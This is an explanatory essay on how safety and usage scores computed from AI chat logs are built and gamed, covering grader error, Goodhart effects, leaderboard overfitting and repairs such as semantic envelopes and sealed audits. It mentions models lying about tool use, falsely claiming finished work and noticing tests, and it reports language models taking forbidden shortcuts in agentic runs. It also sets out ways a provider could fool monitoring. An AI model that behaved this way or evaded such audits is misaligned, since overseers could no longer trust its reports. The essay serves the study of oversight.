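# Feedback effects and gaming in audit scores computed from AI usage logs

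## How usage logs become a score, and what can move it

Companies that provide AI systems keep usage logs, which are records of how people use those systems. A usage log contains prompts and responses, the model's calls to outside tools, user ratings, metadata such as the time and the product, and counts of tokens, the fragments of text by which providers measure use. A log-based score is a number computed from a usage log to judge a model, its provider, an organisation that deploys it or an employee who works with it. The audited party is whoever or whatever the score judges.

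OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, counts how often its models misbehave per 100,000 assistant turns, or model replies. In the Anthropic Economic Index, Anthropic tracks the automated share of conversations with its Claude models, which is the fraction in which users hand a task over to Claude instead of working through it with the model. Some firms rank their staff by tokens per employee, the amount of text their AI tools process for each member of staff.

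Audit scores computed from usage logs are attractive because they describe real use. Sheahan and Carroll argue in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026) that such evidence narrows the gap between benchmark results and behaviour in deployment. It is also less affected by models that behave differently because they have recognised a test. But a score can fall while the behaviour stays the same, and people who know that a score matters may change what they do. Knowing how a score was produced makes it easier to interpret.

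### From use to score

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how OpenAI turned usage logs into a score. The researchers forecast how often an unreleased model would misbehave, then checked the forecasts by measuring misbehaviour in actual ChatGPT conversations after release.

Whether a conversation can count toward the score depends on the user's settings and the product. Williams and colleagues took conversations only from users who allow OpenAI to use their data for improving models. They excluded Temporary Chats (which are kept out of the user's history), OpenAI employees, ChatGPT Enterprise customers, software that uses the models through OpenAI's programming interface, and the coding agent Codex. They also dropped every conversation with a file attached, because their software could not process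 those. An automatic step then removed names and other identifying details. The researchers caution that the resulting rates best represent this filtered traffic.

Each filter lowers coverage, which is the share of actual use that reaches the log and the sample. Filtering also changes composition, which is the mix of users, products and tasks in the traffic that remains. For example, people who upload a contract and ask for a summary are missing from OpenAI's figures, while people who paste in the same contract as text may be included. If the model misleads one of these groups more often than the other, the filter changes the score.

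The researchers drew a uniform random sample of about 1.3 million conversations from the eligible traffic. Some 700,000 came from two weeks of GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and about 200,000 came from each of three earlier models, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The GPT-5 conversations span three months, so comparing models also partly means comparing different times of year. Sample size also limits which behaviours the score can detect. Sheahan and Carroll note that one event in 100,000 conversations is a rate of 0.001%, and that a behaviour needs a true rate of roughly 0.003% to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample that size. Measured rates of more common behaviours still vary by chance. A behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 turns would produce about 70 cases in a sample of 700,000 turns, give or take about eight.

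A classifier, called the grader, then labels each logged interaction. The grader is usually a language model itself. Here it was GPT-5 Thinking, which followed a fixed set of instructions for each of 20 categories. Eleven categories cover forbidden content, such as hate or help with self-harm. The other nine cover behavior such as the model being audited lying about tool use, claiming to have finished work it hasn't, or remarking in its reasoning that it is being tested. The grader judged only the last assistant turn of each conversation.

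A grader's findings depend on the information it is given. OpenAI's category of fabricated facts covers cases where the model presents something as true although its private reasoning indicates otherwise. Without that reasoning, a grader would have to guess. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader in a test on public conversations, the error in their estimates of concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. They also worried that an OpenAI grader might favor OpenAI models over competitors' models. Using a different grader barely changed the ranking of 15 models, but the replacement, o3, was also an OpenAI model and might share the same bias.

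The next step is to count the labels and divide by the number of turns or conversations. The choice of denominator matters because one lie in a conversation of 20 replies is a rate of 5% per turn but 100% per conversation, so a shift towards longer conversations can lower the per-turn rate without changing the per-conversation rate. For GPT-5.4, the measured rates ranged from 2.2 per 100,000 turns for remarks about being tested to 322.3 for fabricated facts. Clerical errors can also change the results. When registering their forecasts, Williams and colleagues first entered the GPT-5.2 rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Left uncorrected, the error would have made fabrication appear to more than quadruple from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, when it rose by about a fifth.

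Finally, someone acts on the score. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the company has already drawn on this work in designing mitigations and making deployment decisions. An employer might base bonuses on tokens per employee, or a regulator might open an inquiry. Without this step, a log-based score would still have ordinary measurement errors, but people would have little reason to influence it.

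### The score as a formula

For any score that is a rate, one identity gathers up most of these steps:

**M = sum over groups g of w_g × [Se × p_g + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p_g)]**

M is the expected score, ignoring sampling error. The groups can divide the logged traffic in any way, such as by product, country or type of task. The weight w_g is a group's share of that traffic, so the weights add up to one. The true rate p_g is the fraction of the group's turns in which the behaviour occurs. Se, the grader's sensitivity, is the fraction of turns with the behaviour that it flags. Sp, its specificity, is the fraction of turns without the behaviour that it does not flag. Inside the brackets, the first product is the share of the group's turns that are correctly flagged, and the second is the share that are false alarms.

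The same formula gives the automated share of conversations, with "automated" in place of "misbehaving". Tokens per employee needs no grader, because software counts tokens directly. Se and Sp therefore drop out of the formula, and the score is the average of each group's token consumption, weighted by its share of the staff, w_g.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of its turns, and the grader flags 80% of the bad turns (Se = 0.8) and passes 99.5% of the good ones (Sp = 0.995). Out of 100,000 turns, 1,000 are bad, and the grader flags 800 of them. It also flags 495 of the 99,000 good turns. The score is 1,295 per 100,000, or about 1.30%, and more than a third of the flags are false.

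Now let the score fall to about 0.90%. At least three different histories lead there.

| What happened | True rate in all use | True rate in the log | Se | Sp | Score M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.8 | 0.995 | 1.30% |
| The model misbehaves half as often | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.8 | 0.995 | 0.90% |
| A new grader raises fewer false alarms | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.8 | 0.999 | 0.90% |
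| The log loses conversations from a high-rate group | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.8 | 0.995 | 0.90% |

In the first history, the model has improved. The grader correctly flags 400 of the 500 bad turns and wrongly flags about 498 good ones, for a total of about 898 flags. In the second, the provider has replaced the grader. The new one still catches 800 of the 1,000 bad turns but wrongly flags only 99 good ones, for a total of 899.

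In the third history, the log covers two groups. The first makes up 40% of the log and has a true rate of 2.2%, and the second makes up the other 60% and has a rate of 0.2%, so the average is 1%. Then the provider stops storing most of the first group's conversations, perhaps because those customers have signed a contract that forbids it, and the group shrinks to 15% of the log. The average within the log falls to 0.5%, so the score drops as far as it did in the first history, the only one in which the model improved. About 29,400 of the first group's 40,000 turns are now missing from the log. The 1,000 bad turns still take place, but the log contains only about 350 of them.

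The formula also explains why the score fell by less than a third when the misbehaviour halved. False alarms keep the score at about 0.5% or above, however well the model behaves. Statisticians can correct for this using estimates of Se and Sp, but for rare behaviours a tiny error in Sp is enough to spoil the result. For example, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 gave unsafe assistance with self-harm in 3.7 per 100,000 turns. Even if all of those cases were false alarms, Sp would be about 99.996%, so it must have been at least that high. A drop of just 0.001 percentage points in Sp would add one false alarm per 100,000 turns, which is over a quarter of the reported rate.

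A flat score can be as misleading as a falling one. If the true rate in the example rose from 1% to 1.5% in the same month that the provider introduced the better grader, the score would stay at 1.30% and would not show that misbehaviour had grown by half.

For simplicity, the identity uses the same grader accuracy for every group. A real grader may well miss more cases in some languages or in long technical conversations. Se and Sp then need a subscript g too, and a change in the mix of groups can move the score even when every group has the same true rate.

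### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

The idea that a number loses its meaning once people act on it is older than any of these systems, and its best-known form comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, and his colleague Andrew Crockett tried to show that the public's demand for money was predictable. According to Central Banking's profile of Goodhart, *Lifetime achievement*, the monetary shocks of 1972 and 1973 defeated the attempt. Goodhart presented a paper on British monetary control at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975. The paper, reprinted as *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984), describes the trouble the British authorities had running the system they adopted in 1971. It is remembered for the claim that any statistical regularity that economists observe "will tend to collapse once pressure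 is placed upon it for control purposes".

Goodhart was writing about regularities in how economic quantities relate to each other. The version most people now quote as Goodhart's law is broader: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote it in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an essay on the spread of auditing in British universities. She drew on a similar remark Keith Hoskin had published the year before. One of her examples was the upper second-class degree, which became a poorer measure of individual students the more everyone expected to get one.

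Strathern's wording is catchy but not very accurate. A measure may lose a little of its value or a great deal, and some remain useful even when heavily used. A safer term is "Goodhart effect", meaning the weakening of the link between a measure and what it stands for once people act on the measure. This term leaves open how large the effect is in each case. Theorists have since distinguished several formal kinds.

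Campbell's law adds a second harm, which is that the measured activity itself can deteriorate along with the number. Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, stated in the 1970s that the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, the more it attracts "corruption pressures", and the more it tends to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". His evidence was, by his own account, mostly anecdotal. Some American police departments, under pressure over their clearance rates (the share of crimes they solved), failed to record complaints or recorded them only after solving the case. Jerome Skolnick, who studied police work in the 1960s, found that burglars got lighter sentences by confessing to unsolved burglaries, including some he believed they had never committed. One employment office rated its staff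 by the number of people they placed in jobs, and the staff concentrated on the applicants who were easiest to place.

Campbell also compared Chicago's election returns with its census figures. People trusted the census more, even though the vote had elaborate safeguards and the census had hardly any. He thought they were right to, because votes decided who got jobs, money and power, while for a long time nobody had used the census for much. Similarly, even if engineers found a usage log perfectly reliable for tracing faults, that is weak evidence that it will be reliable once a product launch or somebody's pay depends on it.

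Reactivity is a change in behaviour caused by knowing that one is being observed or scored. Psychologists know it from experiments in which participants perform differently because of the attention they are getting. It can occur without a target or a reward. For example, after a firm announces that it stores all prompts, an employee may stop asking the chatbot about a medical worry, even though no score counts such questions. The log then shows less personal use than it did before the announcement.

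In a feedback loop, an audit score affects what people later do or record, which in turn affects later scores. OpenAI's procedure includes a modest feedback loop. When an audit finds a new kind of misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues add it to the list of categories and write grader instructions for it, so later audits count it too.

### Responses and artefacts

A score may move because of a response to the score or because of a measurement artefact. A response is something people or models do differently because the score exists. An artefact is a change in the score caused by recording, sampling or labelling while the behaviour stays the same. In the worked example, the new grader and the lost conversations both produce artefacts.

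A response to a score can be what the score was meant to encourage. If a provider sees a high rate of lying about tools, retrains the model, and the model then lies less, p_g has fallen and users are better off. It would be odd to fault the provider for acting on the score. Gaming is a response that improves the score without improving what the score is meant to measure. For example, an employee who has an AI agent summarise the same document repeatedly raises the firm's tokens per head but produces nothing useful.

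The two categories overlap when somebody changes the record on purpose. A police officer who leaves a complaint out of the books to improve the clearance rate is responding to the measure, but the improvement is still an artefact because no more crimes have been solved. A provider could do the same by moving its most troublesome customers to a product whose conversations it excludes from the sample. A new privacy rule could also cause that change innocently, with the same effect on the score. If someone has kept the weights, the arithmetic can show that the sample's composition has shifted, but not whether the provider meant to improve its score.

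Artefacts and shifts in use can affect a score by amounts comparable to real changes in a model. Williams and colleagues tracked weekly misbehaviour rates and found that, for the median category, the rate varied more within the life of a single model than from one model to the next. For the categories with the largest swings, it varied more between models. Part of the weekly movement may reflect real changes in behaviour, because OpenAI adjusted the models' standing instructions during that time. In a cleaner comparison, GPT-5.4 answered conversations from its predecessor's period and then from its own. The model and the grading were the same both times, but the measured rate for a category still differed by a factor of up to about 2.5. A provider could easily mistake a fall of that size for the effect of a new safety measure.

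## Why a published score can improve while the harm stays the same

A provider can lower its misbehaviour rate in several ways, only some of which make users safer. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four kinds of failure in which a measure diverges from its purpose: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Several often occur at once, but distinguishing them is useful because a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

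### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

A regressional Goodhart effect occurs because every measure contains some error, so choosing the best score selects partly for luck as well as quality. Suppose a provider tests 20 versions of a model on small samples of logged conversations and releases the one with the lowest misbehaviour rate. That version is probably better than average, but its sample probably also contained few difficult conversations by chance. Its rate will tend to rise after release, although the model has not changed.

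A short calculation gives the size of the effect. Let V be the true quality of a version and M its score, both measured as distances from the average, with higher values better. Assume that M = V + noise, where V and the noise are independent and normally distributed (bell-shaped), V has variance 1 and the noise has variance s². The variance of M is then 1 + s². The best estimate of V from a score m has the form b × m, and b is right when the leftover error, V − bM, is uncorrelated with M. The covariance of V and M is 1, so this requires 1 − b(1 + s²) = 0. Solving for b gives

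**E[V | M = m] = m / (1 + s²)**

A version that scores 2 has an expected quality of 1.6 if s² is 0.25, 1 if s² is 1, and 0.5 if s² is 3. In OpenAI's audit, the weekly swings for the median category exceeded the differences between models. If those swings were all noise, s² would be above 1 in a single-week comparison, and more than half of a model's apparent lead would be due to chance.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, says this kind seems the easiest to beat, because Bayesian statistics can correct for it. The provider estimates s² from repeated tests of the same version, then multiplies each score's distance from the average by 1/(1 + s²). If every version has the same s², the correction leaves the ranking unchanged, so the same version still comes first, but the provider expects less of it.

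The formula depends on the noise being normally distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same equation with power-law noise, which makes extreme values far more common. If the noise has a heavier tail than the quality, the relationship reverses among the highest scores, where a higher score goes with lower quality. Token counts may behave this way, because a faulty agent that repeats one step all night can use far more tokens than any useful task needs.

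An extremal Goodhart effect occurs when selection reaches a range where the old relationship between a score and what it is meant to measure no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit. Among ordinary chatbots, a lower rate of unsafe answers may well indicate better judgement. But a provider that searches thousands of versions for the lowest rate may end up with one that refuses almost every request. Shrinking the scores does not help, because the correction is estimated from ordinary versions.

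A causal Goodhart effect comes from acting on a correlation without knowing its cause. Suppose employees who use more tokens also get more done, but only because they have more work that suits AI. If managers notice the correlation and tell everybody to use more tokens, token use will rise but output may not, even though nobody has cheated. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a similar case in the training of language models. Long answers may tend to be better because informative answers tend to be long, but selecting for length then produces longer answers that are no better.

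An adversarial Goodhart effect requires somebody whose goals differ from the regulator's. Manheim and Garrabrant consider Campbell's law closest to this kind of effect. Incentives can create the adversary. In one story, which may be a legend, British authorities in India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the reward. Similarly, a provider facing a limit on harmful replies per 100,000 turns could pad its log with harmless automated traffic. Adding a million harmless turns to a million that contain 300 harmful replies would lower the rate from 30 to 15 per 100,000, but users would still receive all 300 harmful replies.

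### Effort that the score does not reward

A score can also do damage when everyone is honest. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies workers with several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. One of its examples is the proposal to pay teachers based on their students' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder, while critics expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test.

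Suppose the employer pays a bonus, α, for each unit of measured performance, and the worker divides effort between a measured task and an unmeasured one. If the measurement is exact and the worker does some of both tasks, the best bonus is

**α = B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂**

B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the value of a little more effort on the unmeasured one. C₁₂ is the amount by which extra effort on one task raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, and C₂₂ is the rate at which the unmeasured task's own marginal cost rises. With B₁ = B₂ = 1 and C₁₂/C₂₂ = 0.5, the bonus should be 0.5, half of what it would be if C₁₂ were zero. If the unmeasured task is worth twice as much (B₂ = 2), the bonus should be zero. When work on one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the employer should pay a larger bonus.

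Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a stronger result for cases where the unmeasured task is essential. A homeowner wants a builder to be careful, which is hard to measure, and to finish on time, which is easy to measure. If the job is worthless without care and the builder finds an hour of work equally burdensome on either task, any bonus for punctuality draws all the effort away from care, so the homeowner does best to pay a fixed sum. They also assume that the builder will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus and will follow instructions about how to divide it between the two tasks.

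The same problem would arise if a provider paid its safety team according to a score like OpenAI's, which leaves out conversations with attached files. The team would have reason to work on text-only conversations first, and the score could fall steadily while the model kept misrepresenting uploaded contracts.

Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, reports a comparable pattern in language models released in 2024 and 2025. Six models told to open files one at a time took a shortcut in all 60 default runs, although Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure ten times out of ten. When the task was to keep an audit trail, the models complied 97% of the time. Shin attributes the pattern to training that rewards the text models produce and ignores how they carry out the work. Outsiders cannot inspect the rewards behind most of these models, so this remains an inference. Compliance rose from 0% to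 75% when Shin removed the tools that made the shortcut possible, so opportunity also mattered.

### When a score can bring about real improvement

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, reach a more hopeful result. They imagine a teacher who grades students on a test and on homework. Suppose an hour of study adds two points to each mark, an hour of cheating on the test adds three points to the test mark, and an hour of copying homework adds three points to the homework mark. If only the test counts, students gain more by cheating than by studying. If both marks count equally, an hour of study adds four points in total and an hour of cheating or copying adds three, so studying is the best choice even though it raises each mark more slowly.

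In general, whether a grading rule can encourage honest work depends on how long it takes to earn the same marks dishonestly. Here, matching an hour of studying takes 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, or 80 minutes in all, so a grading rule can make studying the better choice. If each trick earned five points an hour, the student would need only 48 minutes and could use the other 12 to raise the marks further. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that in such a case no grading rule that rewards higher marks will make the student study. When the dishonest substitute takes at least as long as the honest work, a weighted sum of the marks can make the student study if the teacher chooses the weights well.

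This is a reason for AI audits to use several measures that respond to different tricks. A provider might lower its logged misbehaviour rate by moving troublesome customers to an unlogged product, and lower its complaint count by hiding the complaint form, while a better model would improve both figures. With k measures and a separate trick for each, honest work can compete even if each trick is up to k times as efficient at moving its own measure, because honest work moves them all. This advantage disappears when one trick moves all the measures. Two scores computed from the same log have this weakness, because a provider can improve both by keeping its worst conversations out of the log.

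Kleinberg and Raghavan's result is compatible with Holmstrom and Milgrom's. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, no grading rule can encourage a task that affects none of the marks, because a person can drop it without lowering any mark. Holmstrom and Milgrom's answer in that situation is to stop rewarding the score. Kleinberg and Raghavan exclude that option because they consider only rules under which better marks help the person being graded.

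Kleinberg and Raghavan also assume that the evaluator knows how effort turns into marks, and that the people being judged know the rule and respond to it perfectly. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) relaxes some of these assumptions by allowing for people who do not fully understand the rule and who only want a reasonable chance of passing. Kleinberg and Raghavan consider keeping the rule secret a poor solution, because people can learn about it from its decisions and secrecy favours insiders.

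### Showing the same harm in a lower-scoring form

*Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) examines in detail an adversarial case involving recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts and videos an online platform shows each user. Under the UK's Online Safety Act and the EU's Digital Services Act, regulators increasingly treat numerical safety measures as evidence of compliance. A platform that has to keep such a number low can do so by showing the same harmful video with a different caption, or by promoting a hateful post in a paraphrase that the classifier rates as milder.

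Burnat and Davidson call each form of an item a variant, and they group variants with the same meaning into semantic classes. The auditor publishes four things in advance: the kinds of change to consider, such as paraphrases or new spellings; a checklist of attributes that must stay the same; a method for rating how confidently two variants match; and a minimum confidence. The auditor links each pair that passes, and variants joined by a chain of links form a class. One of their examples contains four sentences that express hatred of women with different verbs. Long chains are risky because small differences between neighbours can add up to a real difference between the ends.

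Let x_v be the share of recommendations that go to variant v. The classifier gives the variant a score m(v) between 0 and 1, and h(v) is 1 if the variant is harmful and 0 if it is not. The platform's score and its true harmful exposure are

**M(x) = sum over v of x_v × m(v)**

**H(x) = sum over v of x_v × h(v)**

The platform passes if M(x) is no higher than the audit budget. A score is manipulation invariant if it depends only on how much exposure each class receives, not on which variants the platform shows within the class.

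A metric that scores variants directly fails this test whenever two variants in the same class have different scores. Burnat and Davidson prove this by comparing a platform that recommends only the higher-scoring variant with one that recommends only the lower-scoring variant. Both platforms give the class all of their exposure, but their scores differ. If the class is harmful, a platform can improve its score by switching from one variant to the other without reducing the harm.

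Their worked catalogue has four harmless items and three harmful classes. Each harmful class contains an original and an altered version that is just as harmful but gets a much lower score.

| Class and variant | Harmful | Direct score | Repaired score | Value to the platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | No | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| B2 | No | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| B3 | No | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.62 |
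| B4 | No | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.66 |
| H1, original | Yes | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| H1, altered | Yes | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| H2, original | Yes | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| H2, altered | Yes | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| H3, original | Yes | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| H3, altered | Yes | 0.12 | 0.90 | 0.74 |

Suppose the budget is 0.10 and the auditor uses direct scores. The platform does best by recommending only the altered version of H2, which scores 0.10. The platform then passes the audit with a true harmful exposure of 1.0, the maximum. At a budget of 0.20, it switches to the altered version of H1, which is worth more to it and scores 0.15, and its true harmful exposure stays at 1.0.

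### Scoring each variant by the worst of its class

Burnat and Davidson's repair, the semantic envelope, gives every variant the highest score in its class. The altered version of H2 now scores 0.85 instead of 0.10. At a budget of 0.10, the platform's best option is to recommend only the harmless item B3, so its harmful exposure is 0. At 0.20, the best mix is about 92.6% B4 and 7.4% altered H1. Its average score is 0.926 × 0.14 + 0.074 × 0.95 = 0.20, and its harmful exposure is 0.074.

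The auditor can also calculate a ceiling on harmful exposure that holds whatever the platform's aims are. Every harmful variant in the catalogue has a repaired score of at least 0.85, so a harmful exposure of H adds at least 0.85 × H to the average. If the average is at most 0.20, H is at most 0.20/0.85 = 0.235. The platform's actual exposure is lower, at 0.074, because its harmless recommendations account for much of the 0.20 allowed. Direct scores give no useful ceiling, because the lowest direct score of a harmful variant is 0.10. The same calculation then gives a ceiling of 0.20/0.10 = 2, and exposure can never exceed 1.

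The envelope is the least conservative repair that gives all variants in a class the same score and scores no variant lower than the classifier originally did. The shared score must therefore be at least the highest original score in the class, and the envelope sets it at exactly that level. Giving each variant the class average would also remove the benefit of swapping, but it would cut the score of the original H1 from 0.95 to 0.55, even though the classifier had correctly recognised it as dangerous.

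| Scoring method, at a budget of 0.20 | True harmful exposure | Certified ceiling | Value to the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1.000 | None below 1 | 0.820 |
| Class average | 0.146 | 0.421 | 0.683 |
| Highest in class | 0.074 | 0.235 | 0.672 |

These ceilings assume that the auditor has labelled every variant correctly. To allow for mistakes, Burnat and Davidson add an error term:

**H(x) ≤ M(x)/α + Δ(x)**

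M(x) is now the repaired score, and α is the lowest repaired score among the classes labelled harmful. Δ(x) is the share of recommendations that go to wrongly labelled variants. With α = 0.90, a budget of 0.20 and Δ(x) of at most 0.18, the ceiling rises from 0.222 to 0.402.

An auditor cannot base the error term on the average accuracy of its labels. Even if 99% are right, a platform can devote all its recommendations to a harmful variant mislabelled as harmless, which makes Δ equal to 1. Burnat and Davidson therefore ask for an error bound for each variant. They estimate that three independent judgements on each of 20 variants would take about an hour of annotators' time. But a low probability of error on each label protects only against a platform that does not know which labels are wrong, because a platform that finds a mistake can still exploit it in full.

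The repair also works only if the classifier recognises at least one variant in every harmful class. If the highest score in some harmful class is 0.05, α is 0.05, and a budget of 0.20 gives a meaningless ceiling of 4. Burnat and Davidson recommend reporting such a class separately as uncertified. Requiring closer matches between variants can create the same problem. In a smaller example, raising the minimum confidence from 0.70 to 0.90 put the two versions of H2 in separate classes, so the altered version went back to its own score of 0.10 and α fell from 0.85 to 0.10.

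All the numerical evidence is synthetic. Across 500 random catalogues with a budget of 0.20, the platform's best strategy produced an average harmful exposure of 1.00 under direct scoring and 0.116 under the envelope. But the random generator gave every harmful class a low-scoring variant that was slightly more valuable to the platform, which almost guaranteed a large gap. Burnat and Davidson also used some classes from HateCheck, a public test set for hate-speech detectors, but invented the classifier scores and the values to the platform. In that test, exposure was 0.472 under direct scoring and 0.172 under the envelope.

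The proofs do not depend on these simulations, but they require a fixed, published protocol with a finite list of variants. They do not cover a platform that invents new kinds of variant, lobbies for a looser protocol, tampers with the classifier or withholds data the auditor asks for, including logs.

### What a version for chatbot replies would need

To apply this method to a chatbot, an auditor would have to decide what counts as a variant. The natural unit is a reply together with the conversation and tool records needed to judge it, because the same words can be harmless in one conversation and dangerous in another. The auditor also needs the record of tool calls to check whether a test reported in a reply was actually run.

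The auditor would have to list the changes that leave the harm the same. Candidates include rewording a reply, translating it, spreading its instructions over several replies, and moving them into an attached file. Adding a warning is harder to classify, since some warnings make a reply safer and others don't. For each type of misbehaviour, the auditor would also have to specify what must stay constant for the harm to count as the same, such as the amount of practical help in a reply about weapons, or the truth of a claim in a reply about finished work.

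A chatbot also writes new text each time, so there is no finite catalogue. An auditor could generate paraphrases of every logged reply and use the highest score the grader gives any of them, but this would greatly increase false alarms. Suppose the grader wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless texts, as in the earlier worked example, and the auditor checks 100 paraphrases of each reply. If the errors were independent, about 39% of harmless replies would have at least one flagged paraphrase. Graders tend to repeat their mistakes on similar texts, so the true figure would be lower, but false alarms could still far outnumber real cases of a behaviour that occurs a few times in 100,000 turns.

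Exposure would also need a new definition, because a platform chooses what to recommend, whereas chatbot users choose the questions and the provider influences the replies through training and standing instructions. The auditor would have to compare models on the same mix of questions. Otherwise, a change in what people ask could look like a change in harmful exposure.

### What repeated publication gives away

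An audited party can learn little about the underlying sample from one published score, but a great deal from a long series of them. It can then raise its score by fitting the quirks of that sample, without improving in general. This problem is well known in machine-learning competitions, where contestants repeatedly submit predictions and the organiser scores them against hidden labels and posts the results on a leaderboard.

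Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that requires no knowledge of the subject. The attacker submits many random sets of yes-or-no answers and keeps those that score at least 50%. By luck, most of these agree with the hidden labels slightly more often than not. The attacker then takes a majority vote among them on every question, which combines their small advantages into a larger one. With k submissions against n hidden labels, the attack inflates the score by at least the order of √(k/n). In the paper's simulation, the leaderboard computed scores from 4,000 of 12,000 labels. The attacker's final answers did well on those 4,000 and no better than chance on the other 8,000.

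A provider could do much the same thing by accident. If its engineers test hundreds of model versions on one stored set of conversations and keep every change that lowers the score, some of those changes will lower it only on that set.

One defence is the reusable holdout, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues developed for analysts who want to check many findings against the same reserved data. The analyst computes a result on open training data, and a program repeats the calculation on the reserved data and compares the two. If the results are close, the program returns only the training result, which reveals very little about the reserved data. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the reserved result with random noise added. But Blum and Hardt point to proofs that, under a standard assumption about computational difficulty, no efficient method can accurately answer many more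 than n² questions when each question may depend on earlier answers, where n is the number of reserved data points.

Blum and Hardt's own method, the Ladder, gets around that limit by publishing a new score only when a submission beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. It also rounds the scores it publishes. With scores between 0 and 1 and a margin of 0.01, a contestant can trigger only about 100 improvements, however many attempts they make. For k submissions and n labels, the error in the best published score is then at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). Going from 10 submissions to 1,000 on 4,000 labels multiplies √(k/n) by ten but raises the Ladder's bound by only about 13%.

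This protection interferes little with an honest competition. When Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to 1,785 submissions from a contest on the competition site Kaggle, the ranking hardly changed. But participants can weaken the protection by using multiple accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of data needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds.

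The Ladder would suit a provider choosing between candidate models. It would not suit a regulator monitoring a released model, because it never reports a deterioration. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, analyse a scheme that counts deteriorations too. An AI system earns a reward whenever its loss, a measure of its errors, falls on a sealed audit. "Sealed" means that the test material is fixed and that the system cannot choose, alter or inspect it. If E_t is the loss after step t, the reward for that step is E_(t−1) − E_t, which is negative when the system gets worse. Adding up the rewards gives

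**(E₀ − E₁) + (E₁ − E₂) + … + (E_(T−1) − E_T) = E₀ − E_T**

All the intermediate terms cancel, so the total reward equals the overall improvement. A system cannot earn extra by getting worse and then recovering.

Mittal and Gupta extend the result to audits that use a finite sample. If the loss on the sample is within Δ of the true loss for every version that the system could reach, the total reward exceeds the true improvement by at most 2Δ. The starting loss can be off by Δ and so can the final loss, but the number of steps in between makes no difference. For N possible versions, n randomly drawn test cases and losses between 0 and R, the following bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

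**Δ ≤ R × √(ln(2N/δ) / (2n))**

This guarantee is weak for rare misbehaviour. With 1,000 possible versions, 700,000 test turns and 95% confidence, 2Δ is about 0.0055, or 550 per 100,000 turns, which is more than any rate OpenAI measured for GPT-5.4. Statisticians have tighter bounds for rare events, but an auditor would still need a very large sample to certify a small improvement.

The theorem also fails if the scheme rewards improvements and ignores deteriorations, since a system can then collect rewards indefinitely by alternating between a better and a worse state. Separately, releasing too many scores from a small sample can make progress look greater than it is. In one of Mittal and Gupta's experiments, an attacker saw 8,000 scores based on only 200 test cases. Its apparent progress exceeded its true progress by 3.24 units of loss, and the gap was above the 2Δ threshold of 1.64 in all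 20 runs. The theorem still holds, because the sample's error on the versions the attacker found was much larger than the Δ used to set the threshold. Using a fresh subsample for each score cut the gap to 1.37. The Ladder eliminated it, as did rounding the scores or publishing only one.

Scores computed from live usage logs do not meet the sealing condition, because the provider's decisions affect which conversations take place, a problem studied as performative prediction. Mittal and Gupta found that scoring a system on material it had selected for itself overstated its progress by a factor of about 40. A fixed set of old conversations is closer to a sealed audit, as long as the provider does not train on it, but it becomes less representative as people's use changes. Drawing a new sample every month keeps the audit current and prevents providers from fitting the quirks of one sample, but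 they can still fit the grader's blind spots, which stay the same until somebody changes the grader.

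## Employees and users who change their use because it is counted

People whose AI use is counted also decide what goes into the usage log. Some use a tool more than their work requires, while others avoid it or take their questions elsewhere. In 2026, employees at several large technology companies ran up their token counts to look good on internal rankings, a practice that became known as tokenmaxxing.

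### The token leaderboards of 2026

A Meta employee used company data to build a leaderboard called Claudeonomics, after Anthropic's Claude. It ranked more than 85,000 employees, displayed the top 250 and gave them titles such as "Token Legend". *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026), citing the technology news site The Information, put total use at over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million per employee. The top user used 281 billion, roughly 400 times the average.

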